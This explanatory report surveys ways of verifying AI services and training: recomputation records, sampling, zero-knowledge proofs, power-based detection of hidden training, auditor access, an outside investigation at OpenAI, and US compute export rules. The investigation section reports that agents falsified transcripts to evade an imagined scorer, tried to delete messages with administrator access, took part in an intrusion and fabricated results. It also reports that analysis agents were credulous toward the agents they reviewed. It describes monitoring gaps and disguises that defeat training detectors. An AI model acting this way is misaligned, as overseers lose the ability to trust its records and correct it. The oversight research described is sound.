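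An auditor also can't tell from a positive result what changed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78 per cent of substitutions and only 8 per cent of small changes in randomness. But the audit also flagged the right model 61 per cent of the time when the service had switched that model between minimum and high reasoning effort. A customer might well want to know about that change, but would be wrong to accuse the provider of using another model.

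*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, which customers of GPT or Claude do not have. They can compare a reseller with the developer's own service, as Zhang and colleagues did, but they have no independent copy of the model to check that service against. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to work within this limit by using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show their users.

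### Recomputing an answer

A verifier who has the weights, the prompt and the settings can run the model again and compare the results. The two answers often differ even when the original was reported honestly, so requiring an exact match is unreliable.

Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment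 in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

A cryptographic hash therefore doesn't work for this comparison, because changing one digit of the input changes the hash completely. The verifier needs a record that tolerates small errors but not large ones.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds a record from activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing each token. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large numbers least. The provider stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. Storing all the activations in that layer would take 8,192 bytes per token for the smallest model tested. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day would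 have to store about 8 terabytes of these records a day.

The verifier feeds the whole answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and counts how many of the 128 values have the wrong order of magnitude. It rejects the answer if there are more than 38 mismatches. Honestly generated answers from different chips and software had at most 28. Answers to a secretly altered prompt had at least 67, and those from a different model had at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, though Ong and colleagues warn that the margin is small for mild quantisation.

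TOPLOC also has a more basic gap. It shows that the named model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues fill this gap by checking the random choices. In many systems, the software chooses the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for that token, T is the temperature (the randomness setting) and gᵢ is a random number. A short number called a seed determines all the random numbers. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, only rounding can make them choose different tokens.

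More than 98 per cent of tokens matched in the tests. When two tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below the verifier's own choice. Rounding is a good explanation if the verifier's choice scored 7.31 and the provider's 7.30, but not if the provider's scored 3. The average gap over 300 tokens distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, and only the text and the seed had to be stored. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

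A second version of DiFR compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. It needs 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In one hard test, where the provider and the verifier used different chips, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

An honest system can produce deviations about as large as those from a mild form of quantisation, as a widely used software library did with one model. Karvonen and colleagues left the library's results out of the main comparison for that model, and conclude that users have to decide which differences they will accept.

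In the restaurant case, recomputation could confirm that a particular model had written "cracked supporting wall" in response to a particular prompt. But the verifier would need the exact prompt, so recomputation might be impossible under zero data retention. For a closed model, the verifier would also have to be the developer or someone the developer had given access.

### How many answers to check

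Checking every answer would be expensive, so verifiers check a random sample. If a fraction p of the answers are false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of answers are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. That chance is about the same whether the service gives a million answers or a billion. If only one answer in a thousand is false, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent.

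This assumes that every check gives the right result. If a check detects only half of false answers, p is effectively 0.5 per cent, and 300 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one. A check that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest answers will produce about three false alarms in 300, as many as the real cases the verifier expects to find. The provider must also be unable to predict which answers the verifier will check.

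Sampling is good at catching a provider that cheats regularly but very unlikely to find a single bad action. If an agent filed a false report in one of 50 million runs, checking 300 runs at random would have a 0.0006 per cent chance of including that run.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a certain model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that a model with those weights produces the answer when given the customer's prompt.

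These proofs are still very slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 986 seconds to generate the commitment for a 13-billion-weight model and 803 seconds to prove a single pass, which yields one token. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof.) At 803 seconds per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take nearly 19 days. A more general system from 2025 needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model, or about 61 days for the same answer. By comparison, TOPLOC's records take 0.26 milliseconds per token.

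Proving a model's output has been getting faster. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. zkLLM did the same for a model about 190 times larger in a third of the time, though different hardware may explain part of the improvement.

An auditor could also ask for proofs of only 300 randomly chosen tokens, which zkLLM could produce in under three days for a 13-billion-weight model. That would be acceptable for an occasional audit, but the largest models have far more weights.

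### Checking a training run

An inspector may also want to know how a developer produced a model, for example to enforce a limit on the computation used in training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for this. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in memory, which an inspector could collect later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could gather a large stock of untracked chips. The system would not affect consumer devices.

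The developer's proof would be a variant of "proof of learning", which rests on recomputation. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each using some of the data. Suppose the developer divides the run into segments, saves a checkpoint (a full copy of the weights) after each, and records which data it used. Let Wᵢ be the checkpoint at the start of segment i, Dᵢ the data for that segment and F the training procedure. The inspector reruns the segment and checks that

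‖F(Wᵢ, Dᵢ) − Wᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ ε,

which means that the result is within a small distance ε of the next checkpoint. The inspector has to allow some distance because of rounding. If the segments pass, the inspector has evidence of both the data and the amount of computation. A snapshot from a chip that fits no declared run would suggest that the developer had hidden one.

Sampling saves less work here than it does with answers, because a run has fewer segments and each takes a lot of computing. If the developer has falsified 100 of a run's 1,000 segments, the inspector needs to rerun 29, about 3 per cent of the original computation, for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the developer has falsified only ten, the inspector needs to rerun about 260, which for a 90-day run would take over three weeks on the same number of chips.

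Some of the methods developed since then are in use, though for narrower purposes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces the good ones. Computers that the organisers had no reason to trust generated the answers, and TOPLOC checked them up to 100 times faster than they were generated. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid work and faced penalties for invalid work, without knowing which answers the organisers would check. The checks verified the answers used in training but did not recompute the training itself.

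Shavit's snapshots depend on chips that support inspection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related design in which chips would measure their own computing activity using meters that manufacturers would have to add.

### Telling training from inference by power use

A compute provider's bill doesn't show whether a customer trained a model or just ran one, but the chips' physical behaviour often does. Running a model, called inference, passes data forward through it. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Power often dips briefly during the update. In a large training run, the chips also alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the whole building's power consumption rises and falls.

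Four studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor could recognise these patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200 chip.

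In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe but gave the monitor examples only of the operator's declared work, with none of training, and it flagged everything else. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated what an inspector could learn from one power meter for an entire facility.

| Study | Evidence | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
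|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | At least 96% detected in five minutes | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% in a day |

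Disguise made training harder to detect in three of the four studies, but it also made training less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The most effective disguise against the building's meter left the speed unchanged, but in small-scale experiments the model needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to learn as much. If that held for a large model, a 90-day run would take between 174 and 330 days on the same chips, and the inspector would have that long to detect it.

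Kimpson's approach looks the most promising because an inspector doesn't have to foresee every disguise. However, it depends on clean recordings of the declared work. If the recordings are corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and didn't test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in a real data centre. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but even 110 an hour would overwhelm an inspector who had to investigate each one. Inspectors could instead look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

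The source of the readings also affects how far an inspector can trust them. A compute provider can use the chips' own readings to check on a tenant, because the tenant doesn't control the underlying machine. The data centre's owner does control it, so an inspector checking the owner needs those readings to be protected in hardware. An inspector's own probe avoids that problem, but it requires access to the building and protection from tampering by the owner. The facility's meter is the easiest to install, but it only detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can be mistaken for training.

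Network traffic may also provide evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that network switches could help identify large training runs, because the chips in such a run exchange data in characteristic patterns. None of the four power studies tested this.

An auditor would learn little about agents from even a perfect classifier of this kind, because an agent that files a false report uses a chip in much the same way as one that answers tenants' emails. *INTELLECT-2* also shows that the boundary between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning. A data centre that only generated answers for a training run elsewhere would correctly be classified as doing inference.

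### Undeclared machines

Like attestation, all these methods cover only what somebody has declared or an inspector has found. A customer can test only the endpoint they know about, and a verifier can recompute only the answers that the provider hands over. In the sampling formula, p is the fraction of false answers among those on the list, and an answer left off the list cannot be selected, however large k is.

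A meter on a building's main supply does somewhat better, because it also measures any undeclared machines inside. But it can't detect machines in a second building, and inspectors have no reason to meter a building they don't know about.

This is why Shavit's proposal includes the chip supply chain. Inspectors could compare the number of chips manufacturers had sold a company with the number in its declared data centres. If the sales records showed 10,000 chips and the inspectors counted 9,600, the other 400 might be broken, resold or running in another building. The inspectors would have to find those chips before checking what the chips had computed.

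## What outside auditors can examine inside AI companies

Even an inspector who had found all of a company's chips would need the company's help to learn what its AI agents did on them. Internal deployment is the hardest setting to audit, because only the company holds the records and no customers or outside testers see the system. The model may also differ from the company's public models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public versions' guardrails.

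Internal agents also do far more work than people can read about. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time. People at Anthropic review about thirty summaries a week from its monitoring of coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). One summary may cover many runs, and the two figures come from different disclosures, but people evidently see very little of this work directly.

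OpenAI says that another model reviews about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of roughly 30 minutes. METR estimated in October that the monitoring could cover only about 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Both figures can be right because coding is only part of what internal agents do, but a reader who knew only OpenAI's figure would probably have thought that the monitoring covered nearly everything.

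For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results. The count excludes incidents that nobody noticed, so the true number may be much higher.

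Outsiders may not know whom to ask about a company's internal controls. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI studied what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about theirs. They found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no named role that can withdraw the approval.

### Levels of access

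Suppose that the false report about the restaurant had come from an agent that an AI company was testing internally. What an auditor could find out would depend on what the company let the auditor see:

| Access | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| Answers only | How often the model turns a noise into a cracked wall when it gets similar complaints |
| Reasoning text | Whether the agent expressed doubt before it sent the report |
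| Weights | Whether the model's internal activity resembles its activity in known lies |
| Training data and checkpoints | Whether training rewarded alarming reports, and when the habit appeared |
| Staff | Who let the agent submit forms, and what they expected it to do |
| Infrastructure logs | Which run sent the form, and how it reached the internet |

Researchers call access to an AI system "black-box" when it covers only the system's answers, "white-box" when it also includes the model's internals, and "grey-box" when it is somewhere in between. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and independent researchers and users have black-box access. Regulators may have grey-box or white-box access.

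These labels describe access to the model, but for attribution, logs and transcripts are usually more useful than the weights. An auditor with the weights but no logs could spend months studying the model's tendency to exaggerate without finding out which run had contacted the city. The weights and training data become important when investigators want to know why the agent did it and whether it will do it again.

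### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

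AI companies resist such access because it may expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked whether an auditor could make do with less access if the company provided more of something else. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audits, and varied three resources: access to the model's internals (ℓ), the number of queries (n) and the size of the probe (p), which stood for computing power. For each combination they recorded

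P(ℓ, n, p) = the best audit score that any of their probe designs achieved.

If two combinations of query count and access give the same P, an auditor can substitute one for the other. For example, if 1,000 queries that return only answers gave the same P as 100 queries with access to the internals, a company could refuse that access and offer ten times as many queries instead.

The results depended on the purpose of the audit:

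| Audit | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether a model treats two groups differently | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detecting whether the developer had substituted the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the internals, especially early layers |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one hidden layer; more queries and a larger probe helped modestly |

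It makes sense that queries matter most for the first audit. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, the gap is 0.10. With 50 queries per group, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the measured gap is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.10,

which is as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 queries per group, it falls to about 0.01. An auditor who had the weights would still need a large sample of cases to run through the model.

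The second audit is closer to the problem of internal deployment, where the company under investigation supplies the evidence and could manipulate it. Access to the internals was decisive in that audit. In the third, more access did not always help when the probe was tested on kinds of lies absent from its training data, but more computing power did help.

Goyal and colleagues make a good case that access is not the only thing worth negotiating over. But two of their three audits used very small models, and another method might do better with the same resources. They also did not test the value of logs, which they mention only as something others could add. Their results are therefore of little help in deciding how to investigate an incident.

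### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The fullest such investigation followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

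In late July, METR had published a proposal for what outside investigators should be able to do after a serious incident, which The Decoder summarises. It got part of this:

| METR's proposal | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| See complete transcripts or environments | Most of the relevant transcripts, by the third visit |
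| Interview staff | Yes |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | No; training was out of scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the data | No |

OpenAI's own researchers could not use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would do the same thing again.

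OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents and the test. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The audit examined the agents in detail but could not assess the company's conduct, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope.

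#### How complete was the evidence?

The first sets of transcripts were much less complete than they appeared. OpenAI had chosen about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, the investigators took random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts probably contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

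OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to publish without the data if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because assembling the rest would take too long. But after seeing the 30 per cent estimate, it collected a more complete set and invited the investigators back a third time. Without that visit, the investigators would have missed most of what the agents did, including the falsified transcripts.

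The third visit added 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more. If the agents in the collection had written only 95 per cent of the messages, a result this good would occur about one time in 25, so Wijk and colleagues had good reason to think the collection included nearly all the agents. Some transcripts were incomplete, though, and the investigators estimated that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

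Such a sample could not include messages that had been deleted from the board. When OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents already had administrator access to the server that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and considered it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board.

#### An analyst that had taken part

Three people could not have read all this material. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, which seems reasonable since many had "many millions", they would total 6.5 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read them.

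The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to side with the other agents. One described an act of deception against Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. A second suggested that even this account might be too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the act. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident they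 would have noticed.

A different company's model would have been a better choice in principle, but the investigators were working on OpenAI's premises with its confidential data, and OpenAI gave them free use of its own models. They took no fee but estimate that they received about $400,000 worth of model use. OpenAI also had to remove some safeguards before the model would analyse hacking, a problem that Hugging Face had met with commercial models in July.

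Limits on computing power greatly affected how quickly the investigators could work. OpenAI first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full collection, each for a different kind of behaviour. At five million tokens per transcript, those searches would have taken about 32 hours at the original limit and about three at the final one. The last visit lasted two days. This supports Goyal and colleagues' point that an auditor needs more than access, and shows that a company can restrict an investigation by limiting computing power, even if it doesn't withhold any documents.

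#### Falsified transcripts

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and penalise them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

The investigators found only small, obvious tests. They acknowledged that better forgeries would be harder to find, but expected that if agents had produced any, there would also have been some of middling quality. This argument is reasonable, but the search missed at least one known case, and an earlier search for deception had missed the falsification entirely.

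A separate search found no sign that agents had tried to falsify their recorded reasoning. In that reasoning, they often discussed openly what they were doing to the rest of the record, which is a good reason to give auditors the reasoning text as well as the actions.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about evading people. Press accounts sometimes went further than the evidence, as when Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported that the agents took steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. The difference in motive offers auditors little reassurance, since a transcript falsified to fool a scorer can mislead a person too. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

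### Who sets the terms

The main criticism of the investigation was that OpenAI had too much control over it. The company decided when the investigators could come and which dates they could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. Jackson and Ford (2026) called the investigation's limits "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

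OpenAI seems to have made fairly light use of its right to redact. The investigators' private report had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, along with paraphrases of some others. The investigators also negotiated the right to state whether any important redaction had gone unexplained, and wrote that none had, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

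Redactions can do more damage when they hide the evidence behind an auditor's conclusions. METR later had deep access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Outsiders therefore cannot check an important part of METR's reasoning.

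Wijk and colleagues defended cooperation with OpenAI in their report. OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and collected more data when they asked. The two sides reached agreement on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role. METR depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. The investigators admit that this concern affected their judgement as they drafted and edited the report, but they stand by their findings.

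It is a good defence of what they did in August, because the alternative was probably no outside investigation, but a weaker defence of relying on invitations in future. A company has the least reason to invite investigators when it expects the worst findings, and investigators who hope to be invited back have some reason to be lenient.

#### The agreements of November 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these evaluators may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

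That is a wider range of evidence than the August investigators had, but it is still less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff it may speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

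Apollo's terms still give OpenAI less control than a simple right to redact would. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. An employee therefore can't get embarrassing information into the report just by telling Apollo, but can tell Apollo where to look.

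Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture plainly does not meet. METR accepted free computing credit from OpenAI, which is a much smaller conflict because METR could use the credit only to do the work.

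### An investigator with legal powers

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams reports that they would base it on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. The new body could likewise demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, Arnold and Llerena would limit each investigation to one incident and give some confidential information legal protection.

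Such a body could have asked questions that were out of scope in August, such as why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. The investigators would not have had to worry about being invited back. A duty to preserve records would also have helped, since they had almost no records from before the server was rebuilt on 6 July.

A government investigator with legal powers would still have faced long transcripts and credulous analysis agents, and would have needed the same enormous amount of computing, preferably using a model that had not taken part in the incident. The investigation might also have started later if OpenAI had gone to court over trade secrets. But companies could invite METR in immediately while an official investigation got started, so Congress does not have to choose between the two approaches.

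Arnold and Llerena would open an investigation only after a clear trigger. Aircraft investigators rarely have trouble learning of a crash, but with internal AI systems, the company may be the only party that knows a trigger has occurred. Hugging Face could report the July intrusion to law enforcement because it was the victim. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, nobody outside the company would have had anything to report.

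## Export and customer-identification rules for computing power

Compute providers can help oversee large AI operations only if they know who their customers really are. "Know your customer" (KYC) laws require banks to identify their customers, including whoever ultimately owns a company that opens an account.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to identify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. These duties would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time so that they affected frontier developers and few others. Egan and Heim also argued that controlling rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a government has little influence over a chip once it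 is sold, while a provider can limit how much a customer rents and cut the customer off at any time.

The chip export controls that the US introduced in October 2022 also left a gap for rented computing. The think tank CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, could still rent time on them through third parties.

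In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' names, addresses and means of payment, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement rested on the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation did not remove the legal basis for the requirement to identify customers, which rested on an order Trump had signed in 2021.

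### What the November 2026 rule requires

The department's rule of November 2026 puts most of the work on chip sellers and on data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The bureau is the part of the department that runs export controls. It issued the text as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. (The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order.)

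Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give restricted companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau decides applications case by case.

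The text can apply to a data centre anywhere outside the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law-firm commentary in the National Law Review, points out that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, so the text does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power there. The 2024 proposal would have required an American provider to identify that customer.

Data centre operators can need licences too. If an operator buys its chips lawfully and later rents more than the threshold amount to a restricted company, the bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term that export law also uses when goods change hands within a foreign country. The operator then needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, and even if another company imported them.

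Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that data centres must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule does not define the "significant" volume of computing power that triggers this duty, though the bureau probably means the same 12 million.

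#### "Knowledge" and refusal to answer

Ignorance of a data centre's customers may not protect a seller, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects sellers to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers.

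If the data centre can't or won't supply this information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This is probably the most effective part of the rule, because sellers no longer benefit from not asking. It also treats a data centre that has promised its customers confidentiality much like one that is hiding a prohibited use.

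According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers that ship without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need authorisation. A data centre that has received this notice would struggle to claim later that it did not know about the rule.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The bureau calculates the TPP of a chip from its maximum speed:

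TPP = 2 × R × b.

R is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it uses. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion of them per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

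With 8-bit numbers R doubles but b halves, so the result is the same.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Since 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96, access to 758 H100s exceeds the threshold and access to 757 does not. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers, as the figures in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* show:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
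| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a small amount by the standards of frontier AI. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in a year and would need roughly ten years to reach the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The figure may be low because the bureau set out to cover running advanced models as well as training them. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that the new rule formally repeals, would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

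The threshold measures computing speed, not how long the customer has the chips. A restricted company with access to 800 H100s for one day would exceed it, but one that used 700 for a year would not, although it could do about 320 times as much computing.

### A chain of resellers and subsidiaries

Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 900 H100s to a reseller in Ireland. The reseller passes 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, and the other 400 to a Polish software firm that is using them to train a model for the same Shenzhen company. The data centre's accounts list only the Irish reseller as a customer.

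The rule applies despite the reseller because it covers indirect access, including access through an intermediary. The Singapore company counts as restricted because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The Polish firm has no Chinese owner, but the rule also applies when a data centre's customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. Neither user would exceed the threshold alone, but together they do, with access to 14.2 million TPP. The data centre needs a licence if it knows all this.

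The part about providing models is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a European firm whose only connection with China is selling a chatbot to one company there.

If the Polish firm's client is a different Chinese company, the Norwegian operator may not have to add together the computing power it provides to the two companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not make clear whether a data centre must combine what it provides to separate restricted customers. The answer would determine whether the Norwegian operator needed a licence.

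The reseller could also spread the work over several sites. The bureau adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which are connected, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data. However, if a restricted company rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, each provider would stay below the threshold while the company could use 2,100 chips.

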